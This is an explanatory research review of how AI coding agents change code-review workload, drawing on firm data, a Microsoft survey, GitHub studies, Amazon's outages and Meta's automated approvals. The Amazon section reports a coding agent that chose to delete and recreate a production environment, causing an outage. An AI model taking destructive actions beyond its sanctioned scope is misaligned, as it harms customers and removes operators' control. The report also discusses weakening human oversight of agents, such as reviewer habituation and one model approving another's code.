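Assistants had not caused a similar shift. An earlier post on Jellyfish's website, Chen and Stratton's *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, used the descriptions of about 17 million Jira issues from 500 firms to sort engineers' tasks into types. Before AI, 54% of an engineer's tasks were coding that needs little knowledge of the company, such as changing a user interface. That share rose by one percentage point after a firm bought GitHub Copilot or Cursor, so engineers were getting slightly more routine coding rather than moving on to planning or supervision. The post counts tasks instead of hours and would miss a review that nobody listed as a task. Chen and Stratton also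 warned at the time that agents might have very different effects.

### Employment at the firms

In the August version, Chen and Stratton measured a firm's total employment by counting the people who named it as their employer on LinkedIn, and its engineering employment by counting active workers in Jellyfish's data. Neither number changed significantly after the firm adopted agents. The estimates rule out falls of more than 2.9% in total employment and 13.8% in engineering employment.

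The first bound is tight, but it covers all employees, not just engineers. If engineers make up 15% of a firm's staff, losing 13.8% of them would reduce total employment by only 2.1%, which is within the bound. The second bound covers engineers but is too loose to rule out a substantial loss of jobs.

Both bounds concern job losses, but the claim predicts hiring. Suppose engineers spent 12.5% of their hours on review before agents arrived. A 43.4% increase in review would add about 5.4% to their total hours, so a firm with 100 engineers would need about five more to have new hires do all the extra review. An estimate that cannot rule out a 13% fall is unlikely to detect a 5% rise. The study therefore found no sign that firms hired reviewers, but it could have missed hiring on this scale.

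Oversight labour rose, and other results suggest that firms mostly reassigned existing engineers to it. According to Pipeline Mag, the share of workers who did any reviewing rose by 14% in the August version. Pull requests rose by 23%, so the number per reviewer rose by only about 8%, whereas it roughly doubled at the company with the doubling target. Existing engineers had time for the extra reviewing because they had less coding to do.

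A net change in employment near zero could still mean that agents replaced some jobs while cheaper software created about as many. The small rise in finished work suggests that neither effect had become large by August. A comparison between firms would also miss anything that affected adopters and non-adopters alike, such as a general slump in hiring. Detecting that would require national employment data.

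### Whether a new reviewer could help

In the November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. Woodruff concludes that a company cannot remove the bottleneck by hiring, because a new engineer does not yet know the code.

The figure only partly supports him, because it measures who reviews code now, not who could review it adequately. Teams often send a change to whoever last worked on the file, out of habit or because a rule requires it, and in a small team almost everyone knows almost all the code. A useful comparison would be how often a colleague picked at random would know the code. Woodruff gives 17.2% for this, but that is exactly 100% minus 82.8%, so it looks more like the share of reviews already done by people who did not know the code, about one in six.

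Firms also found more reviewers among their own staff within months. Unlike new employees, these people probably already knew neighbouring parts of the system. The result is consistent with a shortage of reviewers that lasts as long as it takes to learn the code.

### More drafts, and worse ones

In Chen and Stratton's model, AI changes how many drafts engineers submit and how good those drafts are. More drafts make the review queue longer, and worse drafts take more of a reviewer's time for each one that passes. Together, these effects can make finished work grow slowly even when coding becomes much faster.

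A simple count shows how this might work with the August figures. Suppose every request for changes leads to one further review that takes as long as the first:

| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 123 |
| Share sent back | 13% | 25% |
| Second reviews | 13 | 31 |
| Total reviews | 113 | 154 |

The firm needs 41 more reviews. It would have needed 26 of them even if the drafts had been as good as before, and it needs the other 15 because a higher share of drafts is sent back.

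Pipeline Mag instead argues that the problem is the quality of drafts rather than their number, because pull requests did not get bigger, and that adding reviewers may address the wrong cause. But 23% more pull requests of the same size still means 23% more to read. Comments per pull request rose by 35%, so quality matters more than volume if comments are a better measure of effort than the number of rounds. The published averages don't show which measure is better.

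The distinction affects what a company should do. According to the paper, relief from the effect of poor drafts "would require improvements in the technology itself". That seems too strict as practical advice, because a developer can reject an agent's bad draft before a colleague sees it. Woodruff recommends that developers generate less code, limit the size of each change and review the agent's work themselves. This would shorten the queue, but some of the checking would move from the reviewer to the developer. Extra reviewers would also help, whatever the reason for the queue, but they would cost more per finished change if many drafts had to be sent back for changes.

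Customers do not seem to have received worse software. Bug reports per developer showed no significant change in the November version, and the estimate was slightly below zero. Since pull requests rose 35.7%, that works out to about a quarter fewer bug reports per pull request. Woodruff takes this as a sign that reviewers were catching the faults in weaker drafts, so the bottleneck was acting as a safeguard. The rise in requested revisions fits this explanation, but he notes that the study has no data on outages.

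### Projections to 2031

Chen and Stratton also used their model to simulate the next five years. If review keeps its present pace, finished work rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, finished work rises by 341.4%, to about 4.4 times its present level. These increases average roughly 10% and 35% a year.

Output levels off in the first case because the part of the work that does not speed up limits total output, as in Amdahl's law. Once agents do all the coding and every engineer reviews full-time, output stops growing unless the firm hires more reviewers or finds a quicker way to check code.

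The claim about supervisors would be most likely to hold in the first scenario, where nearly all the remaining work would be oversight and an extra reviewer would add more to output than any improvement in the agents. In the second scenario, the effect on jobs depends on companies' demand for software. If output is proportional to labour, a firm that wanted only 57.8% more software could produce it with about 36% of the labour it would need for the full increase.

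Both numbers are scenarios, not forecasts. The model extends recent rates of improvement over a period longer than coding agents have existed, and better agents might produce drafts that need less review even if people read no faster. The increase of 341.4% also assumes that firms can find enough useful things to build. The gap between the two scenarios is more informative than either number, because it shows how much a company might gain by speeding up review. Woodruff worries that managers will respond by letting one model approve another's work, or by setting targets for time to approval. Recorded approval times would then fall just as they would if the company had improved its tests, and it might be months before anyone noticed the difference.

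### Stricter rules and unusual firms

Review might have slowed because firms changed their rules, not because AI-written code was worse. One of the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed, a junior engineer, described outages caused by AI-generated commits. The company then required a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code. According to Pipeline Mag, only one person on the junior engineer's project could give that approval, and that person looked at the junior engineer's work about once a week.

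A rule like this would lengthen the wait even if the code were perfect. It could also lead to more requested revisions, since senior engineers may be harder to satisfy. One interview does not show how many firms introduced such rules. A good test would compare handwritten and AI-written changes at the same firm, before and after the rule.

The reason for the extra review matters less for the claim about oversight labour than for judging the agents. If a firm tightens its rules because agents caused outages, the extra review is still work that results from using agents. But that work might be temporary, because the firm can relax the rules or let more people approve changes without waiting for a better model.

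As with the GitHub developers, stages other than review may be limiting how much work gets finished. Jellyfish suggests that companies have been cautious and used AI mainly for bugs and maintenance. The study shows that review slowed after firms adopted agents, but it doesn't show how much of the gap between code and finished work would close if review were faster.

The firms are a selected group, since all pay for software that measures their engineers. Woodruff presumes they are more disciplined than most. The firms in the earlier study of assistants had also agreed to take part in research. Such differences do not distort the estimates for these firms, because the method compares each firm with its own past. They do make it risky to apply the estimates to companies that give review less attention.

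*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* also found a loss between code and finished software among developers on GitHub, and it was even steeper than the loss among Jellyfish's customers. But the evidence that labour shifted from coding to review comes only from Jellyfish's data.

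## Reviewers' workload and care, at Microsoft and in public projects

Chen and Stratton had to infer review labour from activity records. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers directly, interviewing 24 developers and surveying 2,590 at one large software company. They don't name the company, but it is evidently Microsoft, where three of the four researchers work and the fourth was an intern.

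### What reviewers at Microsoft report

Most of the interviewees came from two large code repositories, where the researchers approached the people who commented on the most pull requests. For the survey, they emailed a random sample of 28,130 people in July and August 2026, all of whom had commented on code in the previous six weeks. About 9% gave usable answers and 6% finished the survey. The results probably overstate the average engineer's workload, because people who find review a burden may have been more likely to reply and the sample leaves out engineers who never comment.

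The median respondent spent 6–10 hours a week on review, or 15–25% of a 40-hour week, compared with Monperrus's figure of 10–15% for large organisations. The difference is consistent with the rise in review labour that Chen and Stratton estimated. But Newman and colleagues give no earlier figure for the same people, so the survey can't confirm a rise of that size. Of those asked about coping strategies, 34% said they were setting aside more time for review, which is the closest evidence of a rise.

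Respondents who had worked as developers before AI-written code arrived also compared the two periods. The rest of each row saw no change.

| Compared with before AI-written code | More | Less |
|---|---|---|
| PRs that were too large | 60% | 13% |
| Difficulty keeping up with the number of reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Authors who could not explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
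| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Code that was subtly wrong | 40% | 26% |
| PRs without evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
| Descriptions that lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

Some of these problems have become more common but are still not usual. Only 24% of respondents said that at least half the time, authors were unable to explain a change, while 47% said that pull requests were too large that often.

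In the interviews, reviewers complained that authors no longer read the code they submit. One reviewer asked authors why they had made a particular choice and learned that the AI had made it and they had left it unchanged. Another tried to coach an author's AI agent through review comments, while the author only relayed messages. In both cases the reviewer did checking that the author had skipped. Several interviewees also felt pressed for time, and one said that colleagues "want an approval, they don't want a review".

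Survey respondents were less critical of authors than the interviewees were. Among respondents, 31% said authors ignored their comments less often than before, while 24% said it happened more often. They also reported fewer repeated mistakes. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with heavy review loads, such as the interviewees, see more of these problems. If so, a company could have a moderate average review load and still overload the few senior engineers its oldest systems depend on.

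Among 322 respondents, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards questions such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Interviewees explained that AI tools now catch many small errors, which frees people to think about the design, but also that reviewers with too many large changes to read have little choice but to skip the details. The shift can therefore mean that reviews have become better or less thorough.

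Some of the hours spent on review may also replace other work. Respondents agreed, by 44% to 20% who disagreed, that authors discuss design with them less before submitting code. A team that once settled the design in a meeting may now settle it in the PR, which lengthens review without adding to the total work. Review is also losing some of its value as training, as 62% said it felt less like mentoring than before and 19% disagreed. That fits Catalini and colleagues' worry about where future reviewers will get their experience.

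### What teams do about the workload

Respondents picked the two most helpful strategies from those they had used or seen others use. Apart from strategies that involve an AI reviewer, the most popular was expecting authors to review their own work, by hand or with an AI tool, before submitting it. Telling reviewers what the author intended was a close second.

| Strategy | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
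|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own PR first | 41% | 27% |
| Reviewers get more context on the author's intent | 36% | 26% |
| Better documentation of unwritten knowledge | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| PRs must be ready before anyone reviews them | 41% | 15% |
| Limits on the size or complexity of PRs | 18% | 11% |
| More people or hours for review | 31% | 11% |

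The last row is the survey's closest evidence on the claim about hiring. Almost a third of respondents had seen a team put more people or hours into review, so companies do respond to the workload this way. But the question combined people with hours, so the answers could include teams whose existing engineers simply spent more time on review. About a third of those with experience of this strategy ranked it in their top two, compared with about two-thirds for self-review by authors.

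Self-review moves some of the checking from the reviewer to the author, so a company that counts only review hours could overestimate the time saved. Self-review probably still saves time overall when the author already knows what the change is for.

### Why the survey does not show that AI review fails

Of the respondents, 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on pull requests they reviewed, and 82% had personally used AI to review code. Yet Newman and colleagues found no sign that people who used AI review more had less trouble keeping up. Those who had personally used it reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not.

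A survey could easily link AI review with a heavier workload even if AI review saves a lot of time. Suppose one engineer receives five PRs a week and spends an hour reading each by hand. Another receives 12 and uses AI to cut the time for each from an hour to 40 minutes. AI saves the second engineer four hours a week, but that engineer still spends eight hours on review, compared with five for the first. Some interviewees did turn to AI because they were falling behind. One built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill an eight-hour day.

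Reviewers who never started an AI review were also a poor comparison group, because bots commented on most teams' pull requests, so these reviewers could still benefit from AI review.

When the survey asked directly about the tools' effects, 78% of users said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said that it had made them worse. AI had made reviewing faster according to 68%, and slower according to 11%. These are impressions, and METR's early-2025 trial is a reason to distrust developers' impressions of speed. More than half (54%) also said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 28% said that the comments were hard or slow to verify at least that often.

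Newman and colleagues conclude that AI review alone is not enough. That seems right, since most respondents use it and more than half still find it harder to keep up than before. These results don't measure how much harder it would be without AI review. A company could find out by giving the tool to randomly chosen teams first and comparing their review hours with those of the other teams.

### More changes, and more reviews, from the same engineers

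Microsoft's reviewers face more code partly because their colleagues write more with AI. The 40.5% gain that Heilman and colleagues found for weeks of heavy Copilot use, in the company's cloud and AI organisation in 2025, comes from this model of an engineer's expected number of completed PRs in a week:

log *PRs* = α + γ + *b* × *coding hours* + *c* × *browser hours* + β

As in the study of the doubling target, α is the engineer's usual level and γ is the effect of the date on everyone. β depends on how much the engineer used Copilot that week. At the highest level of use, β is 0.34, which means an increase of about 40% (e^0.34 ≈ 1.4). The increase was 21% at low use and 39% at moderate use, so the gain levelled off after moderate use.

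The model holds hours constant, so it leaves out any hours that Copilot saved. The study is observational, but the researchers tested several other explanations for the gain. For example, engineers did not complete noticeably more PRs in weeks when they used AI more in Word, Outlook and other office programs, so general enthusiasm for AI doesn't explain the gain.

In weeks when engineers used Copilot heavily, they reviewed more PRs as well as writing more. This is evidence against the idea that AI turns some engineers into full-time authors and others into full-time supervisors, but it doesn't show that the reviews were equally careful. Microsoft's engineers presumably read most PRs in a browser, and the model holds browser time constant, so some of the extra reviews may have been quicker.

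Their teammates' output changed by only 1–2% in those weeks. The researchers used this test to rule out shared deadlines, but it also suggests that one engineer's extra PRs didn't take up much of their colleagues' time, since the colleagues should otherwise have completed fewer PRs of their own. The test could miss a modest increase in review time, though, because a team shares out the extra reviews and may do them a week later.

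In the weeks of heaviest use, engineers completed 70% more PRs that touched seven or more files, so the extra changes were not mainly small. This fits the complaints in the survey about PR size.

The study excludes command-line agents such as Claude Code, which spread through Microsoft later. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimates that engineers who adopted these agents in early January 2026 merged 24% more PRs over the next four months than they otherwise would have (confidence interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain did not clearly fade. These engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is on top of any gain from Copilot. The researchers acknowledge that merged PRs are not the same as value, that they may have missed declines in quality, and that their employer sells AI tools.

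Murphy-Hill and colleagues also collected comments from engineers who had attended an internal event on agents. One principal-level engineer reviewed colleagues' PRs during the 10–15 minutes it took the agent to respond to a prompt. When engineers review code in time they would otherwise spend waiting, the review costs the company less than an estimate based on recorded hours, provided that switching between tasks doesn't make them careless.

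### How people discuss agents' code in public

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 review conversations about specific blocks of code in 300 public GitHub projects. Conversations that a person started were 11.8% longer when an AI agent had written the code than when a person had.

That difference is small in absolute terms. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so the increase is about one extra comment for every five conversations. The count includes the author's replies, which no person has to write when the author is an agent. The result is also based on only 6,519 conversations about agents' code, and the researchers did not adjust it for the size or difficulty of the change.

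Some of the extra discussion was wasted. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to move part of its work into a separate PR, but when the reviewer asked where the PR was, the agent said it could not create one. Questions about the purpose of the code made up 17% of reviewers' opening comments on agents' code, compared with 31% on people's code.

Zhong and colleagues report that 17.5% of conversations about agents' code led to a related change without further exchanges with the agent, compared with 47.6% for human-written code. This comparison makes comments on agents' code look much less useful than they were, because about two-thirds of the conversations continued when the agent answered. Roughly half of the remaining third led to a change, much as for human-written code. However, changes became less likely in later rounds, so long exchanges with an agent often achieved little.

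These conversations exist only where someone chose to comment. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) looked at whole PRs, including those without comments. They used AIDev, a public dataset of agents' PRs, and compared agents' and people's PRs in projects that had both.

| Recorded review | Agents' PRs, all projects | Agents' PRs, projects with both | People's PRs, projects with both |
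|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| By at least one person | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In projects with PRs from both agents and people, people took part in reviewing agents' PRs almost exactly as often as other people's. Much of the apparent neglect of agents' code in the first column therefore comes from the kind of project that uses agents. This may also explain part of the larger gap that Agarwal and colleagues found on GitHub. Duma and colleagues could not see silent approvals, so some PRs in the first row did have a human reader.

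People wrote fewer review comments on agents' PRs than on people's. In projects with both, they left about 43 comments per 100 agents' PRs and 74 per 100 people's PRs, excluding instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failing check. These instructions made up about a quarter of people's comments on agents' PRs, and including them raises the figures to 60 and 75. Once a discussion started, it tended to run slightly longer on agents' PRs than on people's.

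### Whether reviewers grow careless

Reviewers might start out careful and relax after approving many agent-written changes without trouble. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Habituation at the Gate*, using 400 people in the AIDev dataset who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first tenth of reviews and the last, while the median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

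Approval of human-written PRs in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload is the most likely explanation. They argue that reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more changes but inspect them as closely as before.

The drop in comments is weak evidence that reviewers read less carefully, because a reviewer who reads every line of a good change may have nothing to write. If agents improved during 2025, or developers learned to give them more suitable tasks, approvals would rise and comments would fall even if reviewers read as carefully as before. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality over time.

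*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) included a comparison group, which Yu and colleagues lacked. It followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agents arrived, and 228 developers in projects without agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so Awan attributes the decline to wider changes in software development.

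Awan tested whether agents change how a developer reviews in general, and Yu and colleagues tested whether reviewers come to treat agents' code more leniently, so both could be right. The projects without visible agents in Awan's comparison may still contain a lot of AI-written code that developers submitted under their own names. If such code made reviewers hurry in both groups, the comparison would miss an effect of AI.

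Awan did find that PR descriptions became 76.8% longer, a change specific to projects with agents. Testing also improved slightly. Microsoft's survey respondents said descriptions lacked context less often than before, but interviewees there complained that AI-written descriptions often omit why the author made the change.

In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, but they reported much the same checks for both. To settle whether reviewers' care changes as they gain experience with agents, a study would need to plant known faults in code changes and compare how many reviewers catch early and late in that experience.

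### How far public projects resemble companies

Companies maintain some public projects. Zhong and colleagues' sample apparently includes code from such projects, since one of the review comments they quote concerns HDInsight, a Microsoft cloud product. But many projects that use agents have no second person to check the code, which would break the rules at a bank that requires a colleague's approval. Researchers at Rochester Institute of Technology sorted 25,264 agents' PRs from mid-2025 and found that usually a single developer did both the reviewing and the fixing, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026).

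*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found that occasional contributors to public projects are more likely than core developers to merge agents' code without running automatic checks. A company can make those checks compulsory for everyone.

Other differences suggest that review is less careful in companies. The maintainer of a public project can leave a stranger's PR unread for a month with little consequence, but an employee reviews code for colleagues who share a deadline. One of Microsoft's interviewees mentioned a need to merge three PRs a week. Formal rules don't prevent careless approval under such pressure. At the company that ordered its engineers to double their output, the share of PRs with any human review fell by 21 percentage points.

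For these reasons, the share of PRs that people review on GitHub is a poor guide to the share at a company, especially as most of the data come from 2025. Comparisons within a project are more useful, because the same team and rules apply to agent-written and human-written code. Reviewers on GitHub, for example, answer agents' PRs with instructions, and the same habit appears in the Microsoft interviews. Reviewers at a company that adopts agents will therefore probably spend some time directing the agent, which used to be the author's job.

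## Repair after release: Amazon's outages and surveys of engineers

Reviewers miss some faults, which engineers must repair after release, sometimes while customers wait. A serious failure can also lead a company to require more approvals. Amazon added approval steps after outages in late 2025 and early 2026, although it denies adopting the most widely reported step, a rule that senior engineers must approve their junior colleagues' AI-assisted changes.

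### What failed at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing arm, had a 13-hour outage in a tool that shows customers what they are spending. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, engineers had let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". In a statement in February, Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption.

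The two accounts are compatible, because the agent could have chosen to delete and the wrong permissions could have allowed it. In *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, the software writer Gergely Orosz (2026) holds the engineer responsible for not restricting the agent, but adds that agents can do damage in ways developers don't expect until it happens to them.

The newspaper also reported a second AI-related incident at AWS. Amazon called this false and, according to GeekWire, said the event had happened elsewhere in the company. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon blamed a separate, larger AWS outage in October 2025 on a bug in its automation software.

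*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in a week in March 2026. NDTV summarised internal documents that Business Insider had obtained about two of them. On 2 March the site showed wrong delivery times at checkout, which led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Amazon's AI assistant, Q, was partly responsible. On 5 March the site lost 6.3 million orders after someone deployed a change without formal documentation and approval. Shoppers could not check out or see prices for about six hours.

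Amazon said that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. This was presumably the incident of 2 March. If so, by Amazon's account, AI played no part in the outage that lost about 50 times as many orders.

The Financial Times had seen a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of a "trend of incidents" in recent months. Roytburg says someone removed a reference to these changes before the meeting, and that the newspaper viewed both versions. Whoever removed it may have been correcting a mistake or avoiding embarrassment. Neither version shows how many of the incidents AI caused.

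### Whom the new rules cover

Three measures are easy to confuse:

| Measure | Whom it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Senior approval of AI-assisted changes | Junior and mid-level engineers, according to the briefing note | Amazon denies that it requires this |
| 90-day "code safety reset" | Anyone changing about 335 critical retail systems, with or without AI | Due to end in June 2026 |
| Peer review for production access | Engineers who need access to running systems | Amazon confirmed it and gave no end date |

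The first measure comes from a line in the note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the retail site's technology. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *‘Proceed with caution’* that Amazon told Fortune junior and mid-level engineers did not need this approval. Treadwell may have planned a rule that never took effect, or the note may have been badly worded. Citing the rule as Amazon's past or current policy is therefore unsafe.

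The evidence for the reset is better. During it, engineers had to get two people to review each change to the critical systems, document the change in an internal tool and pass automated reliability checks. This doesn't contradict Amazon's denial, because the rules applied to those systems whether or not the engineer had used AI. Treadwell called the measures temporary and planned to invest in more durable safeguards, including AI-based ones. Amazon does not appear to have announced whether it ended the reset on time or extended it.

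Some of the failures happened because a requirement for two people to authorise a change was missing or bypassed, according to Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, an excerpt from Business Insider's report. Amazon was therefore partly enforcing an existing check. If Amazon is right about the cause of the 5 March outage, a rule that applied only to AI-assisted changes would not have stopped it.

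Amazon does not appear to have hired anyone to do the extra reviewing. It had cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January. Several engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day, but Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages. Roytburg concludes that Amazon needs more humans in the process, but its existing engineers can give more approvals.

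After the outages, Amazon still urged all its engineers to use AI in their daily work, in an October memo published by Terkowitz (2026) in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The memo calls counts of code changes and reviews deeply flawed measures and says long-term outcomes, which should include outages, are better.

### When an extra approval is worth the cost

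An extra approval pays for itself when

*cost of the approver's time + cost of the delay < p × q × L*

Here *p* is the probability that a change would cause an outage, *q* is the share of such changes that the approver would stop, and *L* is the cost of the outage.

Suppose an approval takes half an hour of an engineer's time at $90 an hour, or $45, and the delay costs nothing. The approver stops 30% of the changes that would cause an outage, and each lost order costs Amazon $1, since many shoppers presumably came back later. These figures are invented, but the numbers of lost orders are real:

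| Outage | Lost orders | Assumed cost | An approval pays if the risk per change is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 120,000 | $120,000 | 1 in 800 |
| 5 March | 6.3 million | $6.3 million | 1 in 42,000 |

This supports Amazon's decision to limit the reset to critical systems. If AI doubles the number of changes and each is as risky as before, approvals cost twice as much in labour but also prevent twice as many outages. The threshold at which an approval is worth its cost therefore stays the same.

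*p* is hard to estimate. If a company has had one outage in 10,000 changes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 1,800 to 1 in 400,000. That range includes rates above and below the 1-in-42,000 threshold, so the company cannot tell from a single outage whether the approval is worthwhile. It cannot tell from a period without outages afterwards either. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the next 10,000 changes have a 37% chance of causing no outage even if the approvers catch nothing.

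This uncertainty makes it easy for a temporary rule to become permanent. Managers introduce it just after an outage, when everyone can see the damage, but the time spent on approvals is harder to see because it is spread over many teams, half an hour at a time. Whoever removes the rule will get the blame for the next outage and little credit for the time saved. Amazon introduced peer review for production access after an event that, by the company's own account, had no big impact. If a company requires 10,000 such approvals a month, at half an hour each, they take 5,000 hours, about the work of 30 full-time engineers. An end date like the reset's helps, because someone then has to justify keeping the rule.

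Approvers may also become less careful. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told The Register that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well but soon do "a poor job" (Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). If *q* fell from 30% to 5%, an approval would pay for itself only if at least 1 change in 7,000 would cause an outage like the one on 5 March. Brandwine prefers automatic limits on what agents can do, with a named person responsible for the result. Hembree points out that Amazon sells AI services and would benefit if customers dropped human checkpoints. Brandwine was also describing people who make many small decisions in a row, so a reviewer who sees three or four code changes a day may stay careful for longer.

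### What the surveys asked

Surveys cover far more companies than the Amazon case, but their best-known figures depend heavily on the wording. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) estimates that AI generated or significantly assisted 42% of developers' code. In October 2025, Sonar surveyed 1,149 people who worked in technology, mostly as software engineers, and had used AI in their jobs within the past year.

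New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026) draws on a survey of 200 US managers and executives at companies that use AI to write software. Hanover Research ran the survey for New Relic, which sells software for monitoring systems after release. All the respondents had authority to buy software, so they were potential customers, and they described how their engineers spent their time rather than how they spent their own.

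| Published figure | What respondents answered |
|---|---|
| Sonar: 96% do not fully trust AI code | Anything except "completely agree" to "I trust that AI code is functionally correct" |
| Sonar: 38% find AI code harder to review | It takes more effort than developers' code (27% said less) |
| New Relic: 86% report more repair by senior engineers | "Time senior staff spends fixing code" had increased over 12 months |
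| New Relic: 78% report more incidents | The number of production incidents had increased over 12 months |
| New Relic: 82% had a production failure | At least one problem from AI-written code in six months, including compliance issues |

The 96% includes people who somewhat agreed that they trust the code. Few engineers would completely agree with the same statement about a colleague's code, so the figure is little evidence of distrust of AI in particular. When Sonar asked for a comparison, only 27% to 37% of respondents, depending on company size, agreed that AI-written code was worse than developers' code.

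Sonar's less-quoted results are more relevant to whether oversight cancels the gain. Only about one in five respondents agreed that AI delays releases by requiring extra review and fixes. Respondents spent an average of 24% of their week on "toil", meaning frustrating chores such as debugging poorly documented code, and the share was almost the same for frequent and infrequent users of AI. Of those who used AI several times a day, 25% named correcting its code as a main source of toil, compared with 15% of those who used it weekly or less. But the frequent users were less likely to name searching for information about existing systems. Correcting AI's code may therefore have replaced other chores instead of adding to them, although the two groups may also have had different jobs.

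New Relic's 86% is the share of companies where senior engineers spent more time on repair, so a company where they spent 2% more time counts as much as one where they spent twice as long. The 82% includes problems other than outages, since 30% of respondents reported compliance or governance problems, which can occur while the software works perfectly.

The two surveys differ greatly on outages. In Sonar's, only 4% of those who used SonarQube, the company's code-checking program, and 7% of other respondents said that AI had made outages more frequent. Sonar advertises this gap as "80% more likely". A quarter of all respondents thought AI had improved matters. Sonar asked what effect AI had had, whereas New Relic, judging by the labels on its chart, asked whether incidents had increased, which could happen because a company had grown or released more software. New Relic also ran its survey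 later, when companies were using more AI-written code.

Some widely repeated figures are less well supported. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* says engineers reported losing up to a third of their work week. New Relic's report mentions a third but gives no survey result for it, and the respondents were managers. New Relic also says AI-written code introduces 1.7 times as many critical runtime issues as human-written code, citing CodeRabbit, which sells AI review tools. According to Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, an article sponsored by CodeRabbit, the company compared AI-written and human-written pull requests from 470 public repositories. Reviewers may have caught many of those faults before anyone ran the code.

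All three companies sell tools for checking or monitoring code, so they benefit when AI-written code looks risky. This affects their choice of headlines more than the survey answers, since Sonar itself published the low figures for outages.

### Why the surveys and the code records can both be right

The surveys seem to conflict with two other findings. The revert rate stayed flat at the company with the doubling target, and the number of bug reports per developer didn't change at the 655 firms Chen and Stratton studied. Part of the difference is that total reverts can rise while the rate stays flat. A company that merges three times as many changes at the same revert rate has three times as many reverts to deal with.

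That doesn't explain the bug reports, which Chen and Stratton counted per developer, not per change. But the same number of bugs can take longer to fix. Suppose a team fixes 20 bugs a month, and each takes two hours when the person who wrote the code is available. If half the bugs are now in code that nobody on the team wrote, and these take four hours each, monthly repair time rises from 40 hours to 60. Senior engineers may also get more of the bugs in unfamiliar code, so their repair time could rise even if the team's total did not.

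Developers also correct a lot of AI-written code before they submit it. Sonar's respondents would count that work as repair, but it produces no revert or bug report. An outage that loses millions of orders may also appear in the code records as only a single reverted change. Neither study had data on outages.

Survey respondents may also have misjudged time, as the developers in METR's first trial did, and New Relic's managers were estimating other people's hours. The code records are better evidence on whether a typical AI-written change has more faults, and they give little sign that it does. The surveys are weak evidence that total repair time has risen, and they don't reliably show by how much. A company could measure any increase by recording how many hours each incident takes and which code change caused it, starting before it adopts agents.

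## Replacing the human reviewer: Meta, OpenAI and StrongDM

Amazon responded to its outages by requiring more approvals, but other companies have removed the human reviewer from some or all changes. Meta lets software approve changes that it considers low-risk. A team at OpenAI merges most of its code before anyone has read it, and a team at the security-software company StrongDM forbids people to review code. If they can do this safely, the claim that AI-written code creates work for reviewers is much weaker.

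### Why Meta automated some approvals

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's developers began to produce code faster than their colleagues could read it. In one year, the average number of significant lines in a human-merged diff (Meta's name for a pull request) rose by 105.9%, and diffs per developer rose by 51%. If both averages cover the same diffs, the average developer was producing about three times as much code (2.06 × 1.51 = 3.1). Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the growth to coding agents. Meanwhile, reviewers got to a smaller share of diffs within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands waiting.

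Meta built RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) to shorten its code review queue. RADAR approves and merges some diffs without a person and sends the rest to human reviewers.

### How RADAR decides

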